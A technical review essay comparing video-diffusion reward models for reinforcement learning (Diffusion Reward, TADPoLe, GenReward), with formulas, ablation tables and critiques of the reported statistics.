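VIPER had an exploration bonus and still scored below both RND and AMP. In the first preprint, Huang and colleagues reported this result both with and without standardisation. The ECCV version is more favourable to the standardised variant, which performed better than plain VIPER, especially on Coffee Push and Pen, but still worse than Diffusion Reward. Huang and colleagues suspect that the scale of plain VIPER's log-likelihoods varied so much across tasks that they could outweigh the exploration bonus. Some of VIPER's deficit therefore comes from scaling and is weak evidence about how well likelihood works as a reward.

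A later comparison by Wang and colleagues was much less favourable to Diffusion Reward. They tested it against their own method, GenReward, and against agents trained only on the environment's reward.

| Task | Environment reward only | Diffusion Reward | GenReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker Walk (Control Suite) | 640 ± 74 | 28 ± 2 | 782 ± 110 |
| Hopper Stand (Control Suite) | 646 ± 161 | 776 ± 58 | 821 ± 96 |
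| Door (Adroit) | 60 ± 20 | 0 ± 0 | 90 ± 10 |
| Reach (Meta-World) | 25 ± 5 | 60 ± 10 | 85 ± 5 |

Diffusion Reward improved on the environment reward in two of the four tasks and failed almost completely in the other two. One of the failures was Adroit Door, where Huang and colleagues had reported some of their best results. The score of zero on that task suggests that the method is sensitive to its setup. It doesn't refute the original result, because the two groups used different learning algorithms and Wang and colleagues had an interest in the outcome. The reward may also favour stillness, because a motionless body is easy to predict. That would explain why the method succeeded at standing and failed at walking, but two tasks are too few to establish it.

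### Which parts of the method matter

Huang and colleagues ran most of their ablations on Door and Hammer combined, with three runs per setting. They plot learning curves but give no final success rates. The first preprint shows 95% confidence intervals around these curves, while the published version shows standard errors. With three runs, a conventional 95% interval extends about 4.3 standard errors to either side, so small gaps between the published curves are weak evidence of a real difference.

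The most informative ablation varies the two main design choices, pairing each video model (diffusion or VideoGPT) with each reward (entropy or likelihood) while keeping the encoder the same. Huang and colleagues conclude that the diffusion model and the entropy reward each help, and that the full method benefits from combining them.

The reason the diffusion model helps is less clear. Huang and colleagues attribute its advantage to better modelling of complex videos, and it did predict frames more accurately. On real-robot footage, the LPIPS distance between predicted and true frames was 0.0596 for the diffusion model and 0.1017 for VideoGPT. In Meta-World, though, the distances were 0.0053 and 0.0067 respectively, a small gap compared with the variation between videos. Neither comparison covers Adroit, where the ablation took place. Frame accuracy is also an indirect measure, because an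 entropy reward needs the model to be uncertain in the right situations, and a model can generate sharp frames without being so.

Huang and colleagues tested 2, 5, 10 and 20 denoising steps and found that about 10 worked best. They see this as a balance between the quality and the diversity of the generated frames. If performance depended mainly on the accuracy of the entropy estimate, 20 steps should have done at least as well as 10. Either something else limits performance or three runs are too few to rank the settings.

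The agents learned less well when the denoising process had no random noise, so that the same history always gave the same reward. Huang and colleagues take this as evidence that a random reward encourages exploration. They compare this effect to maximum entropy reinforcement learning, in which the agent earns extra reward for varying its actions.

The comparison is loose because noise unrelated to the agent's actions averages out of the expected return, so it gives no lasting incentive to explore. Removing the noise also changes what the reward measures. In the mug example, a sampler that always picked the most likely frame would give −0.11 in the familiar situation, which is the log-probability of that frame, instead of the negative entropy of −0.39. This change could explain the drop in performance.

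Huang and colleagues varied the scale of the noise from 0 to 40 and found that an intermediate value worked best, which is compatible with their explanation. They also averaged the reward over one to four sampled frames. Using up to three samples made little difference, but with four, learning stalled partway before recovering. They attribute the stall to the lower variance of the reward. But going from one sample to three already cuts the standard deviation by 42%, and going from three to four cuts it by only another 13%. If low variance were the problem, most of the damage should have appeared by three samples.

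**Context length.** One or two past frames worked best, and performance declined slightly with four or eight. VIPER uses 16. Huang and colleagues suggest that a model with a longer context overfits to the experts' exact trajectories and then treats the agent's slightly different ones as unfamiliar. This is plausible because an average Adroit video has only about 22 frames, so eight frames of context cover more than a third of it. The success of a single frame is more surprising, since one frame contains no information about movement. On these tasks, the positions of the hand and the object apparently provide most of the information the reward needs.

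Huang and colleagues also trained the reward model on fewer videos of the three Adroit tasks and tested it on Hammer, the hardest of them. Performance remained good with 10 videos per task instead of 50, a total of 30 videos or roughly 670 frames.

### Tests on real robots

The first real-robot test computed rewards for recorded videos without training an agent. People operated a Franka arm fitted with a multi-fingered Allegro hand and recorded 10 successful attempts to pick up a bowl and 10 videos of random movement. Huang and colleagues' project page shows the recordings, and the reward curves are higher for the successful attempts.

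This is weak evidence because the model trained on the same successful videos it scored, and a model that had merely memorised them would produce the same curves. A further, more detailed comparison of the rewards on real-robot videos favours entropy over likelihood, as the simulated tests do.

The published version adds a stronger test, in which a Franka arm with a simple gripper had to press a button. Huang and colleagues used offline reinforcement learning, where a policy learns from fixed recordings without acting during training. They trained each reward model on 50 expert videos and used it to assign rewards to the recorded steps. They then used the DrQ+BC algorithm to train policies on two sets of recordings, one with only expert data and one that also included attempts in which half the actions were random.

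Matched to the chart's legend in order, the reported successes in 25 trials are as follows.

| Reward | Expert data | Expert and flawed data |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse success reward | 11 | 7 |
| VIPER | 8 | 4 |
| Diffusion Reward | 16 | 11 |

Diffusion Reward came first on both sets, and VIPER did worse than the sparse reward alone. Diffusion Reward's lead over VIPER on expert data was 32 percentage points, about 2.4 times its standard error. Its lead over the sparse reward was 20 points, about 1.5 times its standard error, so that lead could be due to chance.

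DrQ+BC also imitates the recorded actions directly, so some of each policy's success does not come from the reward. The policy in this test therefore needed recorded actions, even though the reward model could learn from video alone.

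## Scoring behaviour against a sentence with a pretrained model

VIPER and Diffusion Reward need videos of an expert at work, so they don't work for a behaviour nobody has recorded. In 2024, Luo and colleagues replaced the expert videos with a sentence, such as "a person kneeling". Their method, TADPoLe (Text-Aware Diffusion for Policy Learning), uses a diffusion model trained on captioned internet images and leaves it unchanged.

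TADPoLe uses Stable Diffusion 2.1, a text-to-image model, and scores one frame at a time. Video-TADPoLe uses AnimateDiff, a text-to-video model built on Stable Diffusion 1.5, and scores short clips. Among the main results, only those for walking come from the video model. The results for static poses and robot manipulation come from the image model, so they support the scoring formula but provide little evidence about video models.

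### From a prompt to a number

The reward for a single step takes six operations.

1. The agent acts, and the simulator renders the next frame.
2. The diffusion model's encoder compresses the frame.
3. The program draws Gaussian noise and a noise level between 400 and 500 out of 1,000, and corrupts the compressed frame.
4. The network predicts the noise twice from the same corrupted frame, once with the prompt and once without.
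5. The program computes an alignment term and a reconstruction term from the two predictions.
6. It scales both terms, compresses them with a function called symlog, and adds them.

If ε is the noise, ε̂(y) the prediction with prompt y and ε̂(∅) the prediction without it, the formulas are

alignment = ‖ε̂(y) − ε̂(∅)‖²

reconstruction = ‖ε̂(∅) − ε‖² − ‖ε̂(y) − ε‖²

reward = symlog(2000 × alignment) + symlog(200 × reconstruction)

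The symlog of a positive number x is ln(1 + x), and the symlog of −x is −ln(1 + x). The function leaves values near zero almost unchanged and shrinks large ones.

Suppose the alignment term is 0.0004 and the reconstruction term is 0.001. Scaling them gives 0.8 and 0.2, and the reward is ln 1.8 + ln 1.2 = 0.59 + 0.18 = 0.77. Doubling the alignment term would raise the reward to 1.14.

A reimplementation should average the squared differences over the latent code instead of summing them. Luo and colleagues write the terms as sums of squares, but they call the alignment term a mean squared error and chose the weights to keep the reward roughly between 0 and 1. Summing over a latent code of 16,384 numbers would give a reward of about 17.6 in the same example.

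In the published pseudocode, the policy chooses its actions from the simulator's state, and only the reward uses the rendered image. The experiments therefore test a visual reward without the difficulty of acting from pixels.

### Why a larger gap counts as better alignment

The more the prompt changes the model's prediction, the larger the alignment term. Luo and colleagues argue that, without a prompt, the model makes the smallest edit that leads to some clean image. If the noisy frame contains features that fit the prompt, the conditional prediction moves further, towards the kind of image the prompt describes. If it contains no such features, the conditional and unconditional predictions stay close.

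They offer this as a hypothesis, and one of their illustrations fits it poorly. They corrupted recorded Dog episodes to noise level 500, then fully denoised them with the prompt "a dog walking". The model reconstructed frames of a walking dog fairly accurately, but where the dog had collapsed, it generated dogs standing upright or walking.

Suppose the dog is lying down, and the model predicts a raised dog with the prompt but a dog on the ground without it. The gap between the two predictions is large, so the alignment term rewards the agent for lying down. This is a reason to include the reconstruction term, because a prompt that pulls the prediction away from the actual frame increases the denoising error.

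The alignment term measures how much the prompt changes the model's prediction, but not whether the change improves it. For example, one component of the noise might have a true value of 1.00, and the model might predict 0.90 without the prompt.

| Prediction with the prompt | Alignment | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 (closer to the truth) | 0.0025 | 0.0075 |
| 0.85 (further away) | 0.0025 | −0.0125 |

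Only the reconstruction term distinguishes the two cases, and it has a tenth of the alignment term's weight. In the earlier example, changing the reconstruction term from 0.001 to −0.001 lowers the reward from 0.77 to 0.41. A frame that the prompt makes harder to denoise can therefore still receive more than half the reward of a good frame.

### What the two terms estimate

Work on image classification explains the reconstruction term better than Luo and colleagues' intuition about naturalness does. Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2023), in *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier*, label an image by adding noise to it, predicting the noise once for each candidate caption, and choosing the caption with the lowest average error. The error stands in for the likelihood bound, so if all captions were equally likely beforehand, the lowest error indicates the most probable caption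 by Bayes' theorem. *A Score-Based Density Formula, with Applications in Diffusion Generative Models* (2024) gives a theoretical justification for using the bound this way.

The classifier depends on using the same noise for every caption. For a photograph of a Great Pyrenees dog, the denoising error varied widely between noise samples, but the difference between the errors for "Great Pyrenees" and "Samoyed" was much steadier. Without shared noise, even thousands of samples were too few to separate classes reliably. TADPoLe also compares two predictions made from the same noisy frame, which removes much of the randomness. But it draws only one noise sample per frame, whereas the classifier used 250 for each of the most promising pet breeds.

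A classifier compares captions for a fixed image, while a reward has to compare images for a fixed caption. It therefore has to subtract the unconditional error, since some frames are easier to denoise than others whatever the agent is doing. Kong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Diffusion via Information Decomposition*, give the exact relationship for an ideal denoiser:

log p(x|y) − log p(x) = ½ ∫ E[‖ε̂(∅) − ε‖² − ‖ε̂(y) − ε‖²] dλ

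λ is the logarithm of the signal-to-noise ratio, and E is the average over noise samples. The bracketed expression is TADPoLe's reconstruction term. By Bayes' theorem, the left-hand side also equals log p(y|x) − log p(y). For a fixed prompt, p(y) is the same for every frame, so the full integral would rank frames by how probable the prompt is given the frame, which is what a text-conditioned reward needs. TADPoLe estimates a small part of this integral, using one sample at one noise level.

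The formula also casts doubt on the claim that the reconstruction term rewards natural behaviour. It subtracts log p(x), the model's estimate of how plausible the frame is without the prompt. A frame that is equally implausible with and without the prompt therefore gets a reconstruction term near zero, and so does an ordinary frame unrelated to the prompt. TADPoLe can favour natural movement only to the extent that the prompt raises the likelihood of natural-looking frames more than that of awkward ones.

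Kong and colleagues also have a counterpart to the alignment term. Replacing the expression in brackets with ‖ε̂(y) − ε̂(∅)‖² gives a second measure of how much information the caption carries about the image. It fluctuates less, because the noise ε no longer appears in it directly, and it can't be negative. Expanding the squares shows how TADPoLe's two terms are related:

reconstruction = alignment + 2(ε̂(∅) − ε̂(y)) · (ε̂(y) − ε)

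For an ideal denoiser, the final product averages to zero over images that match the caption. If it did not, the remaining error would be partly predictable and the denoiser could be improved. The two terms therefore agree on average over matching pairs, though not for each image. An untrained humanoid lying on the ground is not a typical image for the caption "a person walking", so this guarantee doesn't cover the frames scored early in training. Optimizing a policy for high reward can also lead it to frames where the terms disagree.

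There is still good evidence that the alignment term carries useful information. Kong and colleagues used their version of it with Stable Diffusion 2.1, the same model TADPoLe uses, to choose between a correct caption and one with its parts in the wrong order. In a test of relations between objects, it chose correctly 69.1% of the time. An earlier method based on denoising error alone scored 50.0%, no better than guessing, and OpenCLIP, an image–text matching model with the same text encoder, scored 51.4%. Stable Diffusion's accuracy varied by relation and was 78.9% for "sitting on" but only 14.3% for "covered in". These scores used 100 noise levels per image, so a single sample would be less reliable.

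### Why the noise level has to be moderate

Both predictions start from the same noisy frame, so each implies an estimate of the clean image, x̂₀. Rearranging the noising formula gives

‖ε̂(y) − ε̂(∅)‖² = (ᾱ / (1 − ᾱ)) × ‖x̂₀(y) − x̂₀(∅)‖²

The alignment term is the difference between the two estimated images, multiplied by the signal-to-noise ratio. At very low noise levels, the frame is almost fully visible, so both estimates nearly reproduce it whatever the prompt. At very high levels, the prompt can change the estimated image completely, but the multiplier is close to zero (about 0.00004 at the last step of the schedule used by Ho and colleagues). The noise has also erased most of what distinguishes one frame from another, so the prompt has a similar effect on the estimates for good and bad behaviour.

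Luo and colleagues chose noise levels from 400 to 500 after plotting the reward at every level for one image with two prompts, and for one prompt with two images. The matching pair scored most clearly above the mismatched one at middle noise levels. They also warn that at low noise the reward may fall as alignment improves.

Two comparisons are little evidence for the choice, but Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues found something similar on a larger scale. When they classified pet photographs using a single noise level, accuracy was highest near level 500. With more predictions per image, spreading them evenly over all levels worked better than repeating a few levels, perhaps because a few levels give a biased estimate of the bound. The best range may also depend on the distinction being made. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026) samples the whole scale by default but uses only levels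 800 to 999 for tasks about attributes.

### From single frames to short clips

A single frame doesn't show speed, so Video-TADPoLe scores windows of n consecutive frames. AnimateDiff denoises a whole window at once, and Video-TADPoLe computes separate alignment and reconstruction terms for each frame.

Most frames belong to n different windows. With n = 4, frame 10 is the last frame of the window 7–10, the third of 8–11, the second of 9–12 and the first of 10–13. Its reward is the average of the four scores:

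rₜ = (1/n) Σᵢ [symlog(2000 aᵢ) + symlog(200 bᵢ)]

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the alignment and reconstruction terms when the frame is in position i. The program processes each window once and reuses the results for all its frames. Because some windows extend forwards, the reward for reaching frame 10 depends partly on frames 11 to 13. An action can therefore gain or lose reward because of what the agent does up to three steps later.

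Luo and colleagues used noise levels between 500 and 600 for clips, 100 higher than for single images. Each frame in a window gets its own noise sample, so a detail hidden in one frame may be visible in the next. If nothing moved, four frames would contain as much information about the scene as a single frame with a quarter of the noise variance. The model could then remove the noise without much help from the prompt, so clips need more noise for the prompt to matter. In their visualisations, AnimateDiff still reconstructed the Dog well from noise level 700, while Stable Diffusion was already generating much of the picture anew.

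They tried windows of 1, 2, 4 and 8 frames and reported the best for each task. Windows of eight or more frames consistently lowered performance. The agents still learned a coherent, repeated movement, but their poses matched the prompt less well. The information shared between frames could also explain this, since each extra frame leaves less for the prompt to add. If so, longer windows would need more noise, but the paper reports no test that varied window length and noise together.

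### Standing, posing and walking

For the Humanoid and Dog experiments, Luo and colleagues gave the simulator green grass and a blue sky, shortened episodes from 1,000 steps to 300, and started every episode in the same posture. The agents trained with TD-MPC for 2 million steps. The true reward is at most 1 per step, so the highest possible return is 300.

The comparison methods also start from a text prompt. VLM-RM uses CLIP, a model that turns images and captions into vectors, with similar vectors for matching pairs. The reward is the similarity between the frame's vector and the prompt's. For walking, Luo and colleagues built a video counterpart, ViCLIP-RM, which compares the prompt with eight frames at a time. LIV is a CLIP-based model trained further on robot videos. Text2Reward uses a language model, here GPT-3.5, to write a reward function as code that can read the simulator's sensors.

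| Reward | Humanoid standing | Humanoid walking | Dog walking |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 287.7 ± 4.6 | 275.1 ± 9.2 | 280.1 ± 3.1 |
| TADPoLe (standing) or Video-TADPoLe (walking) | 254.4 ± 8.8 | 145.6 ± 48.2 | 60.2 ± 8.8 |
| CLIP (standing) or ViCLIP (walking) | 247.1 ± 16.9 | 25.5 ± 40.5 | 14.7 ± 9.8 |
| Text2Reward | 10.5 | 3.4 | 63.2 |
| LIV | 11.3 | 0.7 | 16.9 |

The values after ± are standard deviations over five runs. TADPoLe reached 88% of the true reward's return on the standing task, but its lead over CLIP is smaller than the uncertainty in the two averages, so this task did not require a diffusion model.

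Video-TADPoLe clearly outperforms ViCLIP at walking, with an average 120 points higher, about four times the standard error of the difference. The ViCLIP humanoid stepped sideways with a lopsided posture, and the ViCLIP dog settled into a fixed pose. Video-TADPoLe still reached only 53% of the true-reward return for the Humanoid and 21% for the Dog. Text2Reward scored slightly higher than Video-TADPoLe on the Dog, though Luo and colleagues describe the Video-TADPoLe dog as the most natural-looking because it took steps.

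Part of the shortfall is to be expected because the benchmark's reward function requires a certain speed to count as walking, and neither the prompt nor the video model contains that threshold. Luo and colleagues also plot the learned and true returns during training and report that they rise together on both walking tasks.

Most of the poses had no true reward function. For these, 25 people recruited through the online platform Prolific watched one video from each trained policy and judged whether it matched the prompt. The table shows the share who said yes.

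| Prompt | CLIP | LIV | Text2Reward | TADPoLe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a person in lotus position" | 52% | 28% | 4% | 60% |
| "a person doing splits" | 64% | 88% | 0% | 84% |
| "a person kneeling" | 48% | 4% | 0% | 64% |
| "a dog standing" | 16% | 0% | 40% | 84% |

TADPoLe was the only method to get a majority on every prompt, so it has a full row of ticks in the paper's main table, but some of the majorities were small. For the lotus position, 15 of 25 people accepted the TADPoLe video and 13 accepted the CLIP video. For kneeling, TADPoLe got a tick and CLIP got a cross, with four more people accepting the TADPoLe video. Each method had only one video per prompt, so the study also doesn't measure how often a new training run would produce the same pose.

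The participants also chose which of two videos looked more natural. The share who preferred TADPoLe to CLIP ranged from 62.5% for the lotus position and the splits to 87.5% for the standing dog. Video-TADPoLe was preferred to ViCLIP by 84% for the walking person and 76% for the walking dog. The standing dog result is hard to interpret as a judgement of naturalness, because only 16% had accepted that the CLIP dog was standing.

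Small changes to the prompt had visible effects. A humanoid trained with "a person standing with hands on hips" first learned to stand, at about 1.5 million steps, and had its hands on its hips by the end of training. Another prompt produced a humanoid with its hands above its head. But users can't control how much each word contributes, and for some prompts the agent could earn reward for looking like the thing the noun names while standing still.

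### Weights, normalisation and two scores for the same task

Luo and colleagues call the learned behaviours zero-shot, meaning that the agent needs neither a true reward nor demonstrations. They trained each policy without either, but they used the true return to choose the weights, comparing five settings on Humanoid standing and walking, two of the tasks in their main results.

| Alignment weight | Reconstruction weight | Standing | Walking |
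|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2000 | 249.8 | 2.7 |
| 1000 | 2000 | 240.1 | 121.2 |
| 2000 | 200 | 262.2 | 226.3 |
| 2000 | 1000 | 195.9 | 152.3 |
| 2000 | 2000 | 218.2 | 90.2 |

Standing works with any of these settings, while walking fails completely when the alignment term has little weight. This fits the claim that alignment is the crucial term. No setting removes the reconstruction term, so the table can't show whether that term helps. The Dog and Meta-World experiments are a fairer test of the chosen weights, which were reused there.

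Another ablation compared symlog with four alternatives, using the same weights and three runs each.

| Normalisation | Humanoid standing | Humanoid walking | Dog walking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symlog | 267.2 | 226.3 | 81.2 |
| None | 239.7 | 4.6 | 35.3 |
| Symexp (the inverse of symlog) | 241.5 | 3.7 | 9.5 |
| Min–max rescaling | 256.8 | 61.3 | 6.2 |
| Standardisation | 236.6 | 134.7 | 5.1 |

Symlog came first on every task. Luo and colleagues suggest that it brings the rewards from different diffusion models to a similar scale, so that one pair of weights works for all of them. The comparison favours symlog somewhat, because Luo and colleagues chose the weights while using it.

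Rescaling and standardisation only stretch and shift their input, so they would not change the ranking of policies if applied to the total reward in episodes of equal length. Yet the walking scores for the three linear options range from 4.6 to 134.7. Either the normalisation changed the balance between the two terms, TD-MPC is sensitive to the scale of the reward, or the runs differed by chance.

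Chance is a serious possibility, because the same task and weights gave a walking score of 226 in both ablations but 146 in the main results. The ablation runs cannot be three of the five runs in the main results. If they were, the other two would average about 25, and the standard deviation of all five would be at least 99, twice the reported 48.

If the two experiments had identical settings, the difference would be about 2.3 times its standard error. The ablation scores for standing and for the Dog are also higher than the main results, by 13 and 21 points. This pattern, which the paper doesn't explain, suggests that the experiments differed in some unreported way, such as window length. The five-run figure of 146 is safer to quote, but it is still imprecise, with a conventional 95% interval from about 86 to 205.

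Luo and colleagues list this variability among the method's limitations. The reward uses fresh noise at every step, so training runs with the same prompt can end in different behaviour. *Solving New Tasks by Adapting Internet Video Knowledge* (Luo, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by an overlapping group, reports 145.8 ± 48.2 for Humanoid walking and 60.2 ± 8.8 for the Dog with the unmodified model. These figures are so close to the original ones that they probably come from the same runs and shouldn't count as a replication.

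### Robot arm tasks

The Meta-World experiments used the image model, with a prompt such as "opening a door" for each task. Agents trained for 700,000 steps with either TADPoLe or CLIP, and each result is an average over ten runs. Both groups also received the sparse success reward. Agents trained on that reward alone had a higher average than either group.

| Task | CLIP | TADPoLe |
|---|---|---|
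| Door Open | 0% | 40.0% |
| Door Close | 79.7% | 100% |
| Drawer Open | 10.0% | 45.3% |
| Drawer Close | 100% | 100% |
| Window Open | 9.7% | 74.0% |
| Window Close | 0% | 30.0% |
| Coffee Push | 4.0% | 18.6% |
| Button Press | 30.0% | 73.0% |
| Soccer | 5.3% | 25.0% |
| Lever Pull | 11.3% | 0% |
| Average | 25.0% | 50.6% |

The average leaves out two tasks, inserting a peg and placing an object on a shelf, where every method failed. TADPoLe did at least as well as CLIP on nine of the ten tasks shown. This is a stronger result than the standing comparison, and it came from a simulated scene that looks quite unlike Stable Diffusion's training images.

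Success varied widely between training runs. For Door Open, Luo and colleagues report a mean of 40.0% and a standard deviation of 49.0, which is what four perfect runs and six complete failures would give. Window Close, at 30.0 ± 45.8, fits three perfect runs and seven failures. The 40% success rate therefore means that most runs never learned the task and a few learned it completely, not that a typical policy opens the door in two attempts out of five.

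Luo, Zeng and colleagues later tested the video version on nine of these ten tasks, with windows of eight frames and a noise level of 700. The unmodified AnimateDiff model averaged 39.8%, compared with 56.2% for the image version on the same nine tasks. This gives no sign that seeing several frames helps with manipulation, but it doesn't prove that the image model is better, because there were only three runs per task and the setups may have differed. Many of these tasks end in a state that a single image can show, such as a closed drawer. The 2025 work focused mainly on adapting the video model to the robot's environment, which improved the results considerably.

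### Denoising errors from newer video models

AnimateDiff adds a motion module to an image model, whereas later text-to-video models such as CogVideoX, Hunyuan and Wan use transformers designed for video from the start. Their denoising errors might therefore give a better reward. *LikePhys* (Yuan, Pizzati and colleagues, 2025) measured something close to what such a reward would need, but did not train agents with it.

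The test uses pairs of rendered videos with the same objects, lighting and camera. One video follows the laws of physics and the other breaks a single rule, such as when a ball bounces back with too much energy or a shadow vanishes. Both videos are given the same noise, and the model's denoising error on each is averaged over several noise levels. A mistake is counted whenever the error on the impossible video is no higher than the error on the valid one. Guessing would give a mistake rate of about 50%.

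| Model | Average mistakes over 12 scenarios |
|---|---|
| AnimateDiff | 60.8% |
| CogVideoX-5B | 49.8% |
| Wan2.1, 14 billion parameters | 43.8% |
| Hunyuan | 43.6% |

Of the 12 models tested, Hunyuan came first by a small margin and AnimateDiff came last, below chance. Yuan and colleagues emphasise the improvement with larger and newer models, and report that the ranking agrees well with human judgements of the videos each model generates. The absolute accuracy is discouraging for someone designing a reward, because even the best model's denoising error favoured the wrong movement in more than two out of five comparisons with appearance held constant.

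The mistakes were also systematic. On waving cloth, eight of the 12 models were wrong more than 75% of the time, so something other than physics must have made the impossible clips easier to denoise. TADPoLe's subtraction of the unconditional error might remove part of this bias, because it cancels whatever makes a clip easy to denoise regardless of the prompt, but the benchmark doesn't test this. Providing a reward is also an easier task than the benchmark, because the simulator supplies the physics.

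The weakness may lie more in the denoising error than in the models. *Seeking Physics in Diffusion Noise* (Tang, Zhong and Ding, 2026) found that the middle layers of video diffusion models partly separate plausible from implausible videos, even at high noise levels. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) reports that a linear classifier can predict physical plausibility from a model's internal activations with about 81% accuracy. The information was missing from the compressed video that enters the network, so it must arise during denoising. These tests used other videos, and the classifier needs labelled examples, so the 81% isn't directly comparable with the mistake rates above. But the results suggest that a reward computed from internal activations could respond to differences in movement that barely affect the total error.

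Other recent methods give the video model an image as well as a sentence. *TeViR* (2025) trains its model to predict future frames from a starting image and a description. The image fixes what the robot and the scene look like, so the text only has to specify what happens next. GenReward, by Wang and colleagues, also conditions on text and an image, but it doesn't score the agent's frames by denoising error.

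## Generating a goal video and rewarding resemblance to it

GenReward generates a video of the task from a sentence and an image, then rewards the agent when its own footage resembles that video. Wang and colleagues released the method in December 2025 and presented it at CVPR 2026, a computer vision conference.

The denoising network runs once to generate the target video, and other networks score the agent's frames against it. In Diffusion Reward and TADPoLe, by contrast, the denoising network processes the agent's frames. Generating the target once keeps the reward from fluctuating with a fresh noise sample at every step. The drawback is that the target is a single video, while an entropy or denoising score draws on everything the model has learned about what could happen. If the generated arm approaches a mug from the right, an agent that approaches from the left gets less reward, even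 though another random seed might have produced a video of the arm approaching from the left.

### The video-level reward

The first of GenReward's two terms compares whole clips.

1. Fine-tune CogVideoX-5B, an image-to-video model with five billion parameters, on videos of robots handling objects.
2. Generate a goal video from a text prompt and an image.
3. Take 16 evenly spaced frames from the goal video and 16 from the agent's recent footage.
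4. Compress both sets with the video model's own encoder and flatten each result into one long vector, z(goal) or z(agent).
5. Compute the cosine similarity of the two vectors.

The formula is

r(video) = z(agent) · z(goal) / (‖z(agent)‖ ‖z(goal)‖)

The result is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. Because both sets of frames are evenly spaced, the halfway point of the agent's footage always lines up with the halfway point of the goal video. An agent can therefore lose reward by working faster than the generated robot.

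Cosine similarity also heavily weights whatever stays still. Suppose the goal video shows the agent's own robot and table, and the static background accounts for 95% of each vector's squared length. An agent whose movements have nothing in common with the video would still score 0.95, compared with 1 for a perfect imitation.

In the main experiments, even the backgrounds differ, because the goal videos imitate Bridge, a collection of real robot recordings, while the agent works in the Meta-World simulator. In the example for Pick Place, the prompt was "pick up the blue fork", although the simulated scene has no fork. Wang and colleagues argue that the encoder contains world knowledge that helps with such comparisons. But the encoder was trained to compress and rebuild videos, which doesn't require it to give similar codes to a fork lifted in a kitchen and a puck lifted in a simulator.

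Wang and colleagues also classify GenReward as free of demonstrations. It uses no demonstrations of the target task, but the fine-tuning step uses expert videos of other robots.

### The frame-level reward

The second term rewards individual actions that are likely to lead to a goal image. CLIP, an image–text matching model, picks this image as the frame of the goal video that best fits the task description. A pair of networks then estimates how likely the agent's current situation and action are to lead to that frame.

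A forward–backward representation is a pair of networks. The forward network, F, turns a state and an action into a vector describing where they tend to lead. The backward network, B, turns a target state into a vector describing what tends to lead there. The dot product of the two vectors is large when they match well.

The networks estimate a discounted count of future visits to the target. A visit on the next step counts as 1, and each further step of delay multiplies it by the discount factor γ. With γ = 0.99, an action that is certain to bring the agent to the target once, ten steps later than that, has a count of 0.90. If the chance of getting there is only one half, the count is 0.45. Written M(s, a, s′) for situation s, action a and target s′, the count is approximated by

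M(s, a, s′) ≈ F(s, a, z)ᵀ B(s′) ρ(s′)

Here z identifies the policy that the agent follows afterwards, and ρ(s′) is how common the target is in the training data. The reward uses the goal frame g for both z and the target:

r(frame) = F(s, a, ψ(g))ᵀ B(ψ(g))

where ψ is DINOv3, a pretrained image network that reduces the frame to 384 numbers.

Training should make the estimate for one step equal γ times the estimate for the next, plus a contribution if the agent has just arrived at the goal. The loss therefore needs the state that the agent actually reached. The published loss uses the goal image instead, so it counts every step as an arrival at the goal. It is minimized when the estimate is 1/(1 − γ) for every situation and action, which would give the agent no basis for choosing between actions. The left-hand side of the same equation implies the correct version, so the mistake may be only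 in the printed formula. A reimplementation should use the state actually reached.

The training data may be a more serious limitation. The two networks train during the agent's first 100,000 steps and then stay frozen. On a hard task, an agent rarely gets near the goal that early, so the networks have few examples of how to approach it.

### Results on five hard tasks

The full reward adds both terms to the environment's own reward:

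r = 0.01 × r(video) + 0.00001 × r(frame) + r(environment)

Wang and colleagues tested it with DreamerV3 on five Meta-World tasks of medium or high difficulty: Pick Place, Pick Out of Hole, Bin Picking, Shelf Place and Disassemble. They limited episodes to 256 steps to make the tasks harder. The main comparison used Meta-World's dense, hand-written reward as the environment reward, so it tests whether a goal video improves on a hand-written reward, not whether it can replace one.

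| Task | Dense reward only | With GenReward |
|---|---|---|
| Pick Out of Hole | 193 | 582 |
| Bin Picking | 398 | 822 |
| Shelf Place | 154 | 814 |
| Pick Place | 454 | 796 |

These are large gains, from 1.8 times the original return on Pick Place to 5.3 times on Shelf Place. But partial progress also raises a dense reward, so the returns don't show how often the agent finished the task. The averages and standard deviations are over 10 episodes. The standard deviations describe how much a trained policy's attempts vary, but separate training runs can differ much more, as TADPoLe's results on Meta-World showed.

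The published weights make the gains hard to explain. The dense reward alone contributed between 154 and 454 points per episode on these tasks. The algorithm computes the two extra terms only every 128 steps, or twice per episode. Cosine similarity can't exceed 1, so the video-level term adds at most 0.02 points per episode, and would add at most 2.56 even if every step received it. The frame-level term has no fixed maximum, but its dot product would have to reach 100,000 to add one point.

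These additions seem too small to explain a rise of hundreds of points in returns. But in sensitivity tests on Pick Place, performance dropped when either weight was too small or too large, which suggests that the terms did affect learning. The software may scale them differently from the published description, or some of the gain may be chance variation between runs. Anyone reproducing GenReward would benefit from recording the size of each term during training.

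### Ablations, sparse rewards and an untuned video model

Removing either the video-level or the frame-level term lowered returns on Pick Place. The source of the goal video mattered less. Goal videos in the style of RT-1 (another set of real robot recordings) or the simulated RLBench tasks also gave better results than the dense reward alone.

The supplement has more detailed ablations on Walker Walk, a Control Suite task with distracting backgrounds. For this suite, Wang and colleagues generated goal videos from text without fine-tuning the video model.

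| Version | Return |
|---|---|
| Environment reward only | 640 ± 74 |
| Full GenReward | 782 ± 110 |
| Real video instead of a generated one | 784 ± 67 |
| Random goal frame instead of CLIP's choice | 663 ± 16 |
| SigLIP 2 instead of DINOv3 as image network | 448 ± 122 |
| Frame-level reward without the action | 435 ± 249 |

The generated video was as useful as a real one, which is encouraging for a model that had no fine-tuning. But the method is fragile. Changing the image network or leaving out the action gave a lower return than using no goal video. Picking the goal frame at random removed most of the gain, which is odd because walking has no final state for a single frame to show. The effect of the action also suggests that the software doesn't use the faulty loss, since a constant estimate would be the same with or without the action.

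The tests on the Control Suite, Adroit Door and Meta-World Reach used DrQ-v2 instead of DreamerV3. Diffusion Reward scored zero on Adroit Door in that comparison. The environment reward is a likelier explanation than the learning algorithm, because the reward was dense here but sparse in the original experiments by Huang and colleagues, which also used DrQ-v2.

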